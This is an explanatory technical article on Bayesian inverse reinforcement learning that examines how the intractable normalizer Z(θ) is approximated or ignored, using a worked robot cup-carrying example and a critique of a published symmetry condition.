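# Approximating the normalizer in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

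## What is the normalizer in reward inference, and why is it hard to compute?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from what they do. It starts with behaviour and searches for a reward function, a rule that scores each situation, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function written by a designer and searches for behaviour that scores well. The Bayesian version gives a probability for every candidate reward function instead of a single best guess. Those probabilities depend on the normalizer, a total taken over everything the person could have done. Nobody can compute that total for most realistic tasks, so practitioners use a substitute that is easier to compute, and the choice of substitute can change which reward function the algorithm selects.

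Copying the behaviour directly would avoid the problem, but it generalizes badly. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot driving across a city. If the robot has only copied an expert's turns, it has no basis for choosing a turn at an intersection the expert never visited. But a robot that has learned that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can plan a route through streets that weren't in the demonstrations.

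Many rewards can fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every course of action optimal, so it fits any demonstration, and less trivial rewards often fit equally well. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir described a four-state problem in which a high reward at any one of three states could reasonably explain what the expert did. They concluded that the answer should be a probability distribution over reward functions.

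### Trajectories, rewards and beliefs

The notation here follows Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, who compared the common ways of dealing with the normalizer in robotics. A trajectory ξ is one complete course of behaviour: the sequence of states that a robot arm, say, passes through from start to finish. Ξ is the set of all possible trajectories. Each state has features, numbers that capture what matters to the task. For an arm carrying a cup they might be the distance from the table and the orientation of the cup. Adding the features up along a trajectory gives its feature totals, Φ(ξ), and the usual assumption is that the reward is linear in them:

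R(ξ,θ) = θ·Φ(ξ)

The reward parameters θ are the weights in this sum, and they are what inference tries to recover. Before seeing any data the algorithm has a prior, P(θ), which spreads belief over possible weights. After the person demonstrates a trajectory, Bayes' theorem gives the posterior:

P(θ|ξ) ∝ P(ξ|θ) P(θ)

The factor P(ξ|θ) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with reward parameters θ would have produced ξ. Specifying it requires a model of how people choose.

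### The noisily rational model

People are imperfect demonstrators, so the standard model, also called Boltzmann rational, makes better trajectories more probable without making the best one certain:

P(ξ|θ) = exp(βR(ξ,θ)) / Z(θ)

Z(θ) = ∫ exp(βR(ξ′,θ)) dξ′, taken over all ξ′ in Ξ

The rationality β sets how strongly the person favours higher-reward trajectories. At β = 0 all trajectories are equally likely, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the optimal ones. If two trajectories differ in reward by 1, the better one is e^β times as likely, which is 2.7 times at β = 1 and 148 times at β = 5.

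Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived the same exponential form differently in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They looked for the distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrator's average feature totals and otherwise has maximum entropy, meaning that it assumes as little else as possible. Solving that constrained problem gives log P(ξ) = θ·Φ(ξ) − c, with β folded into θ and the same c for every trajectory. Since the probabilities must add up to one, c = log Z(θ).

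The normalizer Z(θ) makes the likelihood of a choice depend on the rewards of the options the person passed over, as well as the reward of the one they chose. Consider someone who can choose only between trajectories A and B, and who chooses A. Under reward parameters θ₁, A earns 1 and B earns 0. Under θ₂, both earn 1. With β = 1, the numerator of the likelihood is e ≈ 2.72 in both cases, so the numerator alone cannot separate the two hypotheses. The normalizers are Z(θ₁) = e + 1 ≈ 3.72 and Z(θ₂) = 2e ≈ 5.44. Hence P(A|θ₁) ≈ 0.73 and P(A|θ₂) = 0.50, and with equal priors the posterior probability of θ₁ rises from 0.50 to 0.59. Choosing A is evidence for θ₁ because only θ₁ gives the person a reason to prefer A to B.

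*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes this role as calibration. The paper addresses a slightly different problem, inferring the reward a designer had in mind from the one she wrote down, but the property it proves holds here too. Suppose every trajectory's feature totals shift by the same vector Φ₀. Under θ, every trajectory then gains θ·Φ₀ in reward. The numerator and each term in Z(θ) are multiplied by the same factor, exp(βθ·Φ₀), so the probabilities don't change. Without Z(θ), a reward function would appear to explain the observed behavior better simply because it gave every trajectory more reward.

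### One constant cancels and the other stays

There are two normalizing constants in Bayesian reward inference, and the literature does not always keep them apart. Let D be a dataset of K demonstrations, ξ₁ to ξ_K. Written out in full, the posterior is

P(θ|D) = P(D|θ) P(θ) / P(D)

P(D) = ∫ P(D|θ′) P(θ′) dθ′

The evidence P(D) is an integral over rewards and has the same value for every θ. The normalizer Z(θ) is an integral over trajectories and is part of the likelihood P(D|θ). Its value generally changes with θ, so it must be computed again for each θ.

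If the person chose each demonstration separately, the likelihood of the dataset is the product of the individual likelihoods, and each of them brings its own copy of the normalizer:

P(D|θ) = exp(β Σᵢ R(ξᵢ,θ)) / Z(θ)^K

The evidence is hard to compute when θ is continuous, but it does little harm, thanks to an algorithm called Metropolis–Hastings. The algorithm draws samples from a posterior using only ratios of its values at two points. It holds a current θ, proposes a nearby θ′, computes the ratio a of the two posterior values, and moves to θ′ with probability a (or for certain, if a exceeds 1). Over many steps it visits each region of θ in proportion to the region's posterior probability. For proposals that are equally likely in both directions, the ratio is

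a = P(θ′|D) / P(θ|D)

Bayes' theorem expands both posteriors:

a = (P(D|θ′) P(θ′) / P(D)) / (P(D|θ) P(θ) / P(D))

The same P(D) appears above and below, so it drops out:

a = (P(D|θ′) P(θ′)) / (P(D|θ) P(θ))

Substituting the likelihood of K demonstrations gives

a = exp(β Σᵢ (R(ξᵢ,θ′) − R(ξᵢ,θ))) × P(θ′)/P(θ) × (Z(θ)/Z(θ′))^K

Every factor in the last line is easy to compute except the final one. Z(θ) and Z(θ′) are values of the same function at two different points, so they need not be equal.

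Ramachandran and Amir's normalizing constant includes both the evidence and the normalizer of the likelihood, but only the evidence cancels in the ratios their sampler uses. They remark that the constant is hard to compute but that this is "not a problem", since the sampler needs only ratios. That is right for the evidence but not for the likelihood's normalizer. In their model, the person picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(αQ*(s,a)), where α plays the part of β and Q* is the expected reward if the person takes that action and acts optimally from then on. The normalizer sums exp(αQ*) over the available actions so that the probabilities add up to one. This sum does not cancel because Q* changes with the reward function.

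Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay (2012) named this situation "doubly intractable" in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions*, which first appeared in 2006. Metropolis–Hastings is exact only in the limit of infinitely many iterations, and here even one iteration requires an infeasible computation. They suggest the physicists' term "partition function" for Z(θ), because the word "constant" can lead people to drop it by mistake. *A review on statistical inference methods for discrete Markov random fields* (2017), on models of interacting variables such as the pixels of an image, explains "doubly" more simply as meaning that neither the likelihood's normalizer nor the evidence is computable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were using the term for reward inference by 2017. In their case the integral runs over all the reward functions the designer could have written, and evaluating the integrand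 at even one requires solving a planning problem.

Simulating a person whose reward is known does not require computing the normalizer. Haran, Kang and Park, in *Algorithms for Models with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, trace this observation to the first Metropolis paper of 1953. For a fixed θ, the algorithm chooses between two trajectories using the ratio of their probabilities, P(ξ′|θ)/P(ξ|θ) = exp(β(R(ξ′,θ) − R(ξ,θ))). Z(θ) cancels in this ratio because it is the same for both trajectories, but it does not cancel when we infer the reward from behaviour. Most of the statistical methods that Haran and colleagues survey therefore use simulated data to avoid computing the normalizer directly.

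### What the power K does to an error

The exponent in Z(θ)^K magnifies small errors. If an approximation overstates the ratio Z(θ)/Z(θ′) by 10 per cent, the acceptance ratio a is too large by a factor of 1.1 with one demonstration, 2.6 with ten, and 117 with fifty.

More data reduces the effect of a poor prior, but it doesn't remove an error in the normalizer. When the log posterior is divided by the number of demonstrations K, the prior's contribution shrinks as K grows, leaving β times the average reward of the demonstrations under θ, minus log Z(θ). Any error in approximating log Z(θ) remains in that expression at full size, however large K becomes. The posterior also narrows as K grows, so the algorithm assigns increasing confidence to a θ that is off by a fixed amount.

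The same power appears in inverse reward design. One of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' approximations treats the reward the designer wrote as if it were β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces, so it raises a trajectory normalizer to the power β. A larger β means the designer is assumed to be more skilled, and it also increases the effect of any error in the normalizer.

The exponent K assumes that the demonstrations are independent. But when a person corrects a robot's motion several times in a row, each correction may build on the one before. Hoegerman and Losey model such a sequence with a single normalizer that integrates over every possible dataset of K trajectories. This removes the exponent but makes the integral much larger.

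### How many alternatives there are

A grid of nine squares is enough to show the scale of the problem. Put a robot in one corner of a 3 × 3 grid and let it move one square up, down, left or right at each step, without leaving the grid. The number of distinct trajectories is:

| Steps | Trajectories |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24,576 |
| 20 | 805,306,368 |
| 50 | about 2.8 × 10²² |
| 100 | about 1.1 × 10⁴⁵ |

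Every extra step multiplies the count by about 2.8 on average. A computer that scored a billion trajectories a second would finish the 20-step sum in under a second but would need about 900,000 years for 50 steps. Metropolis–Hastings would then require computing the sum again for the next proposed θ′. Haran and colleagues give a comparable figure from physics, where 300 particles with two possible spins each have more than 2 × 10⁹⁰ configurations.

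The normalizer is harder to compute for robot arms because their trajectories are continuous, so it is an integral, which seldom has a closed form. A trajectory of twenty timesteps for an arm with seven joints has 140 free variables, and evaluating the integrand on a grid with only ten points per dimension would take 10¹⁴⁰ evaluations.

### Exact computation by dynamic programming

For the little grid there is a way out, since its 10²² trajectories keep passing through the same nine squares. Let Z_t(s) be the sum of exp(βR) over all trajectories that start at square s and have t steps left. With r(s) for the reward of a single square,

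Z₀(s) = exp(βr(s))

Z_t(s) = exp(βr(s)) × Σ Z_{t−1}(s′), summed over the squares s′ one move away

This works because a trajectory's reward is a sum over its states. The exponential of a sum is a product, and the factor belonging to the first square comes out in front of everything that follows. The grid has 24 possible moves, so 50 steps cost about 1,200 additions. (With β = 0 every exponential equals 1 and the recursion simply counts trajectories, which is where the figures in the table come from.)

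Ziebart and colleagues built their maximum entropy method on a recursion of this kind. A backward pass computes the partition function for every state and action. Dividing an action's value by its state's value gives the probability of taking that action, and a forward pass uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state. Those visits determine the model's expected feature totals, which are subtracted from the demonstrator's average totals to get the gradient of the log-likelihood. The method returns a single best θ rather than a posterior, but the Bayesian version needs the same Z(θ).

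The method in "Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" can scale to large problems of the right kind. The paper models the roads around Pittsburgh as a network of more than 300,000 segments and 900,000 transitions, and fits the model to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers. Even so, it sums over a smaller fixed class of reasonably good paths, partly for speed and partly to limit cycles. On trips held back for testing, the model's predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route actually driven, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model that normalized over the actions at each state, as Ramachandran and Amir's does. That difference is modest, but in principle the two kinds of normalizing can give very different probabilities. If three routes are equally good and two share their first stretch of road, normalizing over whole trajectories gives each route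 a third of the probability, while normalizing at each junction gives the separate route a half and the other two a quarter each, purely because of where the roads fork.

The recursion requires known dynamics and few enough states to store, and it is exact only if the dynamics are deterministic. Where chance affects the next state, Ziebart and colleagues call the correct distribution generally intractable and use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. Over an unlimited horizon, Z(θ) may not even be finite. If each extra step multiplies the number of paths by 2.5 and adds a reward of −0.5, then at β = 1 the total weight of the paths grows by a factor of 2.5 × e^−0.5 ≈ 1.5 per step, and the sum diverges although every reward is negative. Discounting later rewards or fixing the horizon avoids this.

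A robot arm fails the first condition because ten settings for each of seven joint angles and seven joint velocities make 10¹⁴ states, not counting any objects on the table. Roboticists use shortcuts instead, which Hoegerman and Losey sort into three classes. The first ignores the normalizer, treating Z(θ) as the same for every reward. The second estimates it from a limited number of sampled trajectories. The third replaces the whole integral with the value of the best trajectory for θ.

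## How much can each shortcut change the answer in a small example?

Hoegerman and Losey compare the three shortcuts on a problem small enough to integrate the normalizer by hand. A robot arm is learning how to carry a cup, which it can hold at any angle s from 0 (horizontal) to π/2 (upright). A whole trajectory is just one such angle, so the integral over Ξ becomes an integral over s. The person shows the robot one angle. From that the robot must work out whether they want the cup horizontal (θ = 0) or upright (θ = π/2), and it starts out thinking the two equally likely. The reward is

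R(s,θ) = −5cos(θ)(s + 1) − sin(θ)(π/2 − s)

In this example θ is an angle, and cos(θ) and sin(θ) act as the weights on two features. One of the weights is zero under each hypothesis, which leaves

R(s,0) = −5(s + 1)

R(s,π/2) = −(π/2 − s)

The horizontal reward is highest at s = 0 and the upright reward is highest at s = π/2. Each reward falls linearly as the cup tilts away from its peak angle, but the horizontal reward falls five times as steeply.

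With equal priors, Bayes' theorem gives the odds of horizontal against upright as a product of two factors:

odds = exp(β(R(s,0) − R(s,π/2))) × Z(π/2)/Z(0)

The belief that θ = 0 is then odds/(1 + odds). The robot's choice of shortcut changes only the ratio of normalizers, because the first factor comes from the numerators of the two likelihoods.

### The exact normalizers

Both integrals are integrals of a plain exponential:

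Z(0) = ∫ exp(−5β(s + 1)) ds = e^(−5β) × (1 − e^(−5βπ/2)) / (5β)

Z(π/2) = ∫ exp(−β(π/2 − s)) ds = (1 − e^(−βπ/2)) / β

with s running from 0 to π/2 in each. At β = 1 they come to

Z(0) = 0.006738 × 0.99961 / 5 ≈ 0.001347

Z(π/2) = 1 − 0.20788 ≈ 0.7921

So the upright normalizer is about 588 times the horizontal one.

### Four beliefs from one demonstration

Suppose β = 1 and the person holds the cup exactly horizontal, s = 0. Hoegerman and Losey show their results for this example only as plots, so the beliefs below come from a new calculation using their reward function.

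The numerators are e^(−5) ≈ 0.00674 for horizontal and e^(−π/2) ≈ 0.208 for upright. Their ratio, the first factor in the odds, is 0.0324.

With the exact normalizer, the odds that the person wants the cup horizontal are 0.0324 × 588 ≈ 19.1, which gives a belief of 19.1/20.1 ≈ 95.0 per cent.

*Ignoring the normalizer.* The ratio of normalizers becomes 1, so the odds stay at 0.0324 and the belief is 3.1 per cent.

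The maximum normalizer, Z_max, uses only the reward of the best angle. Under θ = 0, the best angle is s = 0, with reward −5, so Z_max(0) = e^(−5). Under θ = π/2, it is s = π/2, with reward 0, so Z_max(π/2) = 1. The ratio Z_max(π/2)/Z_max(0) is e^5 ≈ 148, which gives odds of 4.81 and a belief of 82.8 per cent.

*Sampled normalizer, Z_mean.* Take two fixed samples, s = π/8 and s = 3π/8, the midpoints of the lower and upper halves of the range. Then

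Z_mean(0) = (e^(−6.963) + e^(−10.890)) / 2 ≈ 0.000482

Z_mean(π/2) = (e^(−1.178) + e^(−0.393)) / 2 ≈ 0.4915

The ratio is about 1,019, the odds are 33.0, and the belief is 97.1 per cent. (Z_mean estimates the average of exp(βR), whereas Z is that average times the length of the range, π/2. The length is the same for both hypotheses and cancels.)

| Normalizer | Z(π/2)/Z(0) | Odds of horizontal | Belief that θ = 0 |
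|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 588 | 19.1 | 95.0% |
| Ignored | 1 | 0.032 | 3.1% |
| Z_max | 148 | 4.81 | 82.8% |
| Z_mean, two fixed samples | 1,019 | 33.0 | 97.1% |

The two estimates are less accurate than they appear from the final beliefs. Z_max gives a quarter of the true ratio, and the two samples give 1.7 times the true ratio. The beliefs are still fairly close to 95 per cent because an angle of zero is strong evidence, and when a probability is near one, even a large change in the ratio changes it little.

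Z_max is inaccurate because it depends only on the height of each peak, not its width. If a person wants the cup horizontal, exp(R) drops to about a third of its peak within 0.2 radians, but if they want it upright, the same drop takes a full radian. Someone who wants the cup upright therefore has many more angles that are nearly as good as the best one, which makes any particular angle less likely under that hypothesis. Relative to the peak heights, the true normalizer is 0.200 for horizontal and 0.792 for upright, while Z_max is 1 for both.

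The error from using two samples goes in the opposite direction. Neither sample is close to s = 0, and the region around that point contributes nearly all of Z(0), so Z_mean(0) is 44 per cent below the true average. The upright curve is flatter, and the same two samples give an estimate only 2.5 per cent too low. If the two angles were drawn at random, the belief would be different on every run.

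### Why ignoring the normalizer reverses the answer

The horizontal reward runs from −5 at s = 0 down to −12.9 at s = π/2, while the upright reward runs from −1.57 up to 0. The best possible result for someone who wants the cup horizontal therefore scores below the worst possible result for someone who wants it upright. If the robot compares only the numerators, upright scores higher whatever the person does.

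The difference between the rewards makes this exact:

R(s,0) − R(s,π/2) = −3.43 − 6s

It is negative over the whole range and closest to zero at s = 0, so the 3.1 per cent above is the highest belief in horizontal that this robot can reach at β = 1. Even the demonstration that should be the most convincing evidence for a horizontal cup leaves the robot 97 per cent sure of the opposite.

Dividing by the normalizer provides the calibration that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described. Because Z(0) is also small, the low horizontal scores no longer count against a horizontal cup.

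Most of the error from leaving out the normalizer comes from the "+ 1" in the reward. Deleting it, so that R(s,0) = −5s, raises the reward of every angle by 5 under the horizontal hypothesis. This changes neither the behaviour of a noisily rational person nor the exact belief of 95.0 per cent, but the belief without the normalizer jumps from 3.1 to 82.8 per cent. Z_max gave the same figure because both hypotheses now have a best reward of zero, so both values of Z_max equal 1 and dividing by them has no effect.

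A designer who ignores the normalizer is thus relying on an offset that no demonstration can reveal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows more generally that two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ by some combination of potential shaping and redistribution of reward among possible next states. In a discounted problem, adding a constant to every reward is the simplest case of potential shaping.

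Hoegerman and Losey plot the error from ignoring Z against the shown angle for five values of β from 0.25 to 5. They describe the outcome as a limit: as β → ∞, the robot always learns to carry the cup upright. The formulas above give a stronger result, since the belief in horizontal is below one half for every positive β. At s = 0 the beliefs are:

| β | Exact belief that θ = 0 | Belief when ignoring Z |
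|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 73.7% | 29.8% |
| 0.5 | 85.9% | 15.3% |
| 1 | 95.0% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | under 0.001% |

The gap widens with β because β multiplies the whole reward difference, including the part that has nothing to do with what the person chose. More demonstrations also widen the gap. If the person shows s = 0 three times at β = 1, the odds are cubed in both calculations, so the exact belief rises to 99.99 per cent and the belief without the normalizer falls to 0.003 per cent.

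### Angles between the two extremes

A perfectly horizontal cup is an easy case for Z_max and Z_mean. But people who want a horizontal cup will usually tilt it a little, and then which hypothesis comes out as more likely can depend on the shortcut. At β = 1 and s = π/8 (22.5 degrees), the exact belief in horizontal is 64 per cent. Z_max gives 31 per cent, so the robot picks the wrong hypothesis. The two-sample estimate gives 76 per cent, and ignoring the normalizer gives 0.3 per cent.

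The switching angle is the angle below which the robot concludes that the person wants the cup horizontal. Setting the odds to 1 at β = 1 gives a switching angle of 28.1 degrees for the exact normalizer, 15.0 for Z_max and 33.4 for the two samples. Ignoring the normalizer gives no switching angle, because the robot then always concludes that the person wants the cup upright.

These angles determine how often the robot is right about a person who behaves as the noisily rational model assumes. With a switching angle of c radians, the robot correctly identifies a fraction (1 − e^(−5c))/(1 − e^(−5π/2)) of the people who want the cup horizontal and (1 − e^(−(π/2−c)))/(1 − e^(−π/2)) of those who want it upright.

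| Normalizer (β = 1) | Right when the person wants horizontal | Right when the person wants upright | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 91.5% | 83.4% | 87.4% |
| Ignored | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Z_max | 73.0% | 92.1% | 82.6% |
| Z_mean, two fixed samples | 94.6% | 79.2% | 86.9% |

The exact method is wrong about one person in eight, because at β = 1 people act noisily and one angle gives limited information. No rule can be right more often on average. Ignoring the normalizer is no more accurate than a coin toss. Z_max lowers average accuracy by about five percentage points. It is right 18.5 points less often about people who want a horizontal cup, because it misclassifies many who hold it slightly tilted, and 8.7 points more often about people who want it upright. The two samples lower average accuracy by only half a point, but they are evenly spaced, and a random pair could easily do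 worse.

### Changing β and the number of samples

Hoegerman and Losey measure each shortcut by its belief error, the difference between the belief it produces and the belief from the exact normalizer. For sampling, they hold β at 1 and increase N through 2, 5, 10 and 40, and the error shrinks towards zero. The error for the maximum also shrinks towards zero as they raise β from 0.5 to 40.

The formulas above reproduce the second trend. The error from Z_max, averaged evenly over all the angles a person might show, is 16 percentage points at β = 0.5, 13 at β = 1, 3.4 at β = 5, 1.7 at β = 10 and 0.4 at β = 40. The average falls because the range of angles where Z_max picks the wrong side narrows, from 13 degrees at β = 1 to 3 degrees at β = 5. The error does not fall at every angle. At s = π/12, Z_max gives a belief of exactly one half at every β.

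Hoegerman and Losey then compare the two methods at β = 0.5 and β = 5. Z_mean uses ten random samples, and its answer depends on which ten are drawn, so they repeat the calculation 100 times and report the average with its standard error. Sampling is more accurate at β = 0.5, and the maximum is more accurate at β = 5. The same pattern appears when they average the error at β = 0.5, 1, 5 and 10.

Even the two fixed samples from earlier are enough to produce the crossover. The table gives the switching angle for each method:

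| β | Exact | Z_max | Z_mean, two fixed samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34.5° | 15.0° | 37.3° |
| 1 | 28.1° | 15.0° | 33.4° |
| 5 | 18.1° | 15.0° | 30.0° |

At β = 0.5, the switch is about 3 degrees off with the samples and nearly 20 degrees off with Z_max. At β = 5, it is 12 degrees off with the samples and 3 degrees off with Z_max.

As β rises, the exact switching angle moves down towards the fixed one that Z_max gives, because the normalizer increasingly depends on the best angle alone. This concentration also makes sampling less reliable. The horizontal integrand falls to about a third of its peak within 1/(5β) radians of s = 0, which is 0.4 radians at β = 0.5 but only 0.04 at β = 5. The chance that at least one of ten uniform samples lands within that distance is 95 per cent at β = 0.5 and 23 per cent at β = 5. When they all miss, Z_mean(0) is usually far too small, and the robot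 too readily believes that the person wants the cup horizontal.

Hoegerman and Losey say that the value of β at which the maximum starts to outperform sampling depends on the problem. In the cup example it also depends on the number of samples. At β = 5, the chance that at least one sample lands in the narrow interval rises from 23 per cent with ten samples to over 99 per cent with 200, and drawing 200 angles takes almost no computation. Hoegerman and Losey also point out that uniform sampling requires the robot to know the full set of possible trajectories. In this example the robot does know it, because the cup can only tilt between 0 and π/2.

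## When is it safe to ignore the normalizer?

Leaving out the normalizer reversed the result in the cup robot example, but it changes nothing when Z(θ) has the same value for every reward under consideration. Whether it does depends on how the feature totals are distributed over the possible trajectories, and partly on the designer's arbitrary choice of where to put each feature's zero.

### How the normalizer disappears

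Ramachandran and Amir start from a correct likelihood, in which an observed action has probability exp(αQ*)/Zᵢ and Zᵢ is the sum over the available actions. They multiply these probabilities over all the observed actions and collect the sums into one factor, 1/Z. After applying Bayes' theorem, they absorb 1/Z into another factor, 1/Z′, which they call a constant, and the notation no longer shows that it varies with the reward. When they later prove that their sampler converges quickly, they drop 1/Z′ and keep only the sum of the Q* values.

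The convergence result still holds with the normalizer included. Changing the reward function can change the log probability of one action by at most 4αRmax/(1−γ), where Rmax is the largest reward the prior allows and γ is the discount factor, so including the normalizer only makes the constants in the proof larger.

The posterior is unusable without the normalizing sums. With a uniform prior between −Rmax and Rmax, the sum of the Q* values is largest when every state earns Rmax, whatever the expert did. That reward makes all actions equally good, so under a normalized likelihood it would explain the expert's choices no better than random guessing. The posterior mean would also be badly biased. Raising a state's reward never lowers Q*, so no state could have a negative average reward, even one the expert deliberately avoided. In a 16-state test, Ramachandran and Amir's sampled rewards lay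 close to the true distribution, which suggests that their code kept the normalizing sums. Keeping them adds almost no computation, since the sampler already computes a Q value for every action in every state.

Over whole trajectories the sum is much harder to compute, and there some roboticists really do leave it out. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, and Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, use demonstrations to form a first belief about the reward, which they then refine by asking the person to compare trajectories. Both groups model a demonstration as

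P(ξ|θ) ∝ exp(βθ·Φ(ξ))

The missing factor 1/Z(θ) is a constant only while θ is fixed. Both groups nevertheless substitute the expression into Bayes' theorem, where θ varies, which gives the belief

P(θ|D) ∝ exp(βθ·Σᵢ Φ(ξᵢ)) P(θ)

The comparisons that follow do not have this problem. If the person chooses between two trajectories, the normalizer has two terms, and Bıyık and colleagues compute it exactly, so enough answers can correct a poor first belief. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh) provides the same two-stage method as a software library, but the formula for P(ξ|θ) depends on which model of the person the user selects.

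Hoegerman and Losey cite Bıyık and colleagues, along with two papers on robots that choose their own questions, as examples of work that may not account for the normalizer. The description does not fit the two papers on choosing questions well. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the likelihood of each action with the sum over alternative actions in the denominator.

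Cui and Niekum's *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* is a less clear-cut case. They repeat Ramachandran and Amir's equations and the remark that the sampler needs only ratios. But their robot also learns from actions that a person has marked as bad, and they give a bad action the probability 1 − exp(αQ)/Zᵢ. Without Zᵢ, this would not be a probability, because at α = 1 and Q = 2 it would equal −6.4. Their procedure for choosing what to show the person also explicitly sums exp(αQ) over the actions.

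### A normalizer that does not vary

Hoegerman and Losey prove in their Proposition 1 that a robot can ignore the normalizer when Z does not depend on θ. If Z(θ) = Z for every θ, the factor 1/Z appears in the numerator of Bayes' theorem and in every term of the evidence in the denominator, so it cancels. With K demonstrations, the factor is 1/Z^K and cancels in the same way.

The proposition extends to a normalizer that is only roughly constant. If log Z(θ) varies by no more than ε over the rewards under consideration, ignoring the normalizer changes the odds between any two of them by a factor of at most e^(Kε).

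Ignoring Z is also equivalent to using the exact likelihood with a different prior. Since exp(βΣR) equals the likelihood times Z(θ)^K, the robot behaves as if its prior were P(θ)Z(θ)^K. This prior favours rewards that give high scores to many trajectories, and the bias grows with every demonstration.

Z is most reliably constant when the problem is symmetric. Suppose a robot watches a person who starts in the middle of an empty square room and may be heading for any of the four corners. Every path has counterparts turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, so the four normalizers are equal and the robot can ignore them. If someone puts a table against one wall, some paths no longer have all their counterparts, and the normalizers are no longer all equal.

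### The sphere condition and two counterexamples

Hoegerman and Losey's Proposition 2 gives a condition for safely ignoring the normalizer when rewards are linear, but the condition is neither necessary nor sufficient. Suppose R(ξ,θ) = θ·Φ(ξ), where θ has length 1. They claim that Z does not depend on θ if and only if the set of feature totals is a sphere centred at zero, so that every trajectory's totals have the same length σ and every direction occurs.

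The counterexamples need only one feature. In one dimension, the only unit vectors are +1 and −1, and a sphere of radius σ consists of the points −σ and σ.

Take four trajectories with feature totals −2, −1, 1 and 2. These are four points at two different distances from zero, so they are not a sphere. Yet

Z(+1) = e^(−2β) + e^(−β) + e^β + e^(2β) = Z(−1)

at every β, because changing the sign of θ only swaps the terms. A constant normalizer therefore does not require a sphere.

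Now take three trajectories with a total of +1 and one with a total of −1. The set of totals is {−1, 1}, which is a sphere. But at β = 1

Z(+1) = 3e + e^(−1) ≈ 8.52

Z(−1) = 3e^(−1) + e ≈ 3.82

So a sphere does not guarantee a constant normalizer either, and ignoring the difference changes what the robot learns. With equal priors, if the person demonstrates one of the three trajectories at +1, the exact belief that θ = +1 is 77 per cent. If the person demonstrates the one at −1, the exact belief that θ = −1 is 94 per cent, because picking the only trajectory of its kind is stronger evidence than picking one of three. A robot that ignores Z arrives at 88 per cent in both cases.

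The error in the proof comes from matching individual trajectories. Hoegerman and Losey argue that if Z(θ₁) = Z(θ₂), then every trajectory's reward under θ₁ must also occur as some trajectory's reward under θ₂, and that only a sphere allows this. A solid ball also allows it, as do two concentric spheres, such as the points −2, −1, 1 and 2 in one dimension. Even when the rewards match, Z can differ, because it also depends on how many trajectories have each reward.

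### The correct condition

The condition has to describe how the trajectories are distributed over the feature totals, instead of only which totals occur. Let μ be that distribution, so that μ(v) counts the trajectories with totals v, or gives their density if trajectories are continuous. Then

Z(θ) = ∫ exp(βθ·v) dμ(v)

For unit vectors θ, Z(θ) is the same in every direction at every β if and only if μ is unchanged by rotation about zero. (In one dimension, read "reflection" for "rotation".)

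To prove the "if" half, let U be a rotation. Rotating θ by U gives exp(βUθ·v), which equals exp(βθ·U⁻¹v), so it has the same effect on Z as rotating every feature total v by U⁻¹. If rotating the totals leaves μ unchanged, then Z(Uθ) = Z(θ).

For the "only if" half, let t = βθ. As β and θ vary, t takes every possible value, and Z, as a function of t, is the moment generating function of μ. If Z depends only on the length of t, then μ and its rotated copy have the same moment generating function. When the feature totals are bounded, two distributions with the same moment generating function are identical, so μ equals its rotated copy.

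The normalizers must be equal at every β because they can be equal at a single value by accident. For example, if one trajectory has a return of +2 and three have a return of −1, the normalizers for this reward and its negation both equal 8 when β is about 0.96, but they are 55.0 and 22.2 when β = 2.

This condition is looser than the sphere because it allows totals of different lengths. For example, if the totals follow a bell curve centred at zero with the same standard deviation σ in every direction, they can have any length, yet Z(θ) is proportional to exp(β²σ²/2) for every unit θ. Hoegerman and Losey reject their box-pushing task as a safe case because some trajectories have features near zero and others have features near one, so the totals differ in length. The task is unsafe because all of its features lie on the same side of zero, not because the lengths differ.

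The condition is stricter in other respects. With two or more features, no finite set of trajectories satisfies it exactly unless all the totals are zero, because rotating a single nonzero point produces a whole circle of points. A grid with a fixed number of steps has finitely many trajectories, so ignoring Z there is always an approximation.

The unit length of θ also matters. Palan et al. and Bıyık et al. allow weights of any length up to 1, and then no distribution of trajectory features makes Z(θ) constant. At θ = 0 every trajectory contributes exp(0) = 1, so Z(0) is the number of trajectories. For any other θ, Z(θ) + Z(−θ) is the sum of 2cosh(βθ·Φ(ξ)) over the trajectories, and each term exceeds 2 unless θ·Φ(ξ) = 0. At least one of Z(θ) and Z(−θ) is therefore larger than Z(0), so ignoring the normalizer favours longer weight vectors.

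### The inferred reward follows the raw feature totals

When Z does vary, the error takes a predictable form. Let S = Σᵢ Φ(ξᵢ) be the sum of the demonstrated feature totals. With unit θ and a flat prior, the log posterior without the normalizer is βθ·S plus a constant. The product θ·S is the length of S times the cosine of the angle between θ and S, so it is largest when the two point the same way:

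most probable θ = S/‖S‖

where ‖S‖ is the length of S. Nothing in this formula refers to any trajectory other than the demonstrations. The robot would reach the same conclusion whether the person had a thousand better options or none. Raising β or adding similar demonstrations leaves the peak where it is and only makes it narrower.

The exact calculation also subtracts K log Z(θ), which accounts for the alternative trajectories. Like the method of Ziebart and colleagues, it compares the demonstrated totals with the totals expected from a person with reward θ. Without that term, the robot in effect compares the demonstrated totals with zero, even though there may be no trajectory whose totals are close to zero.

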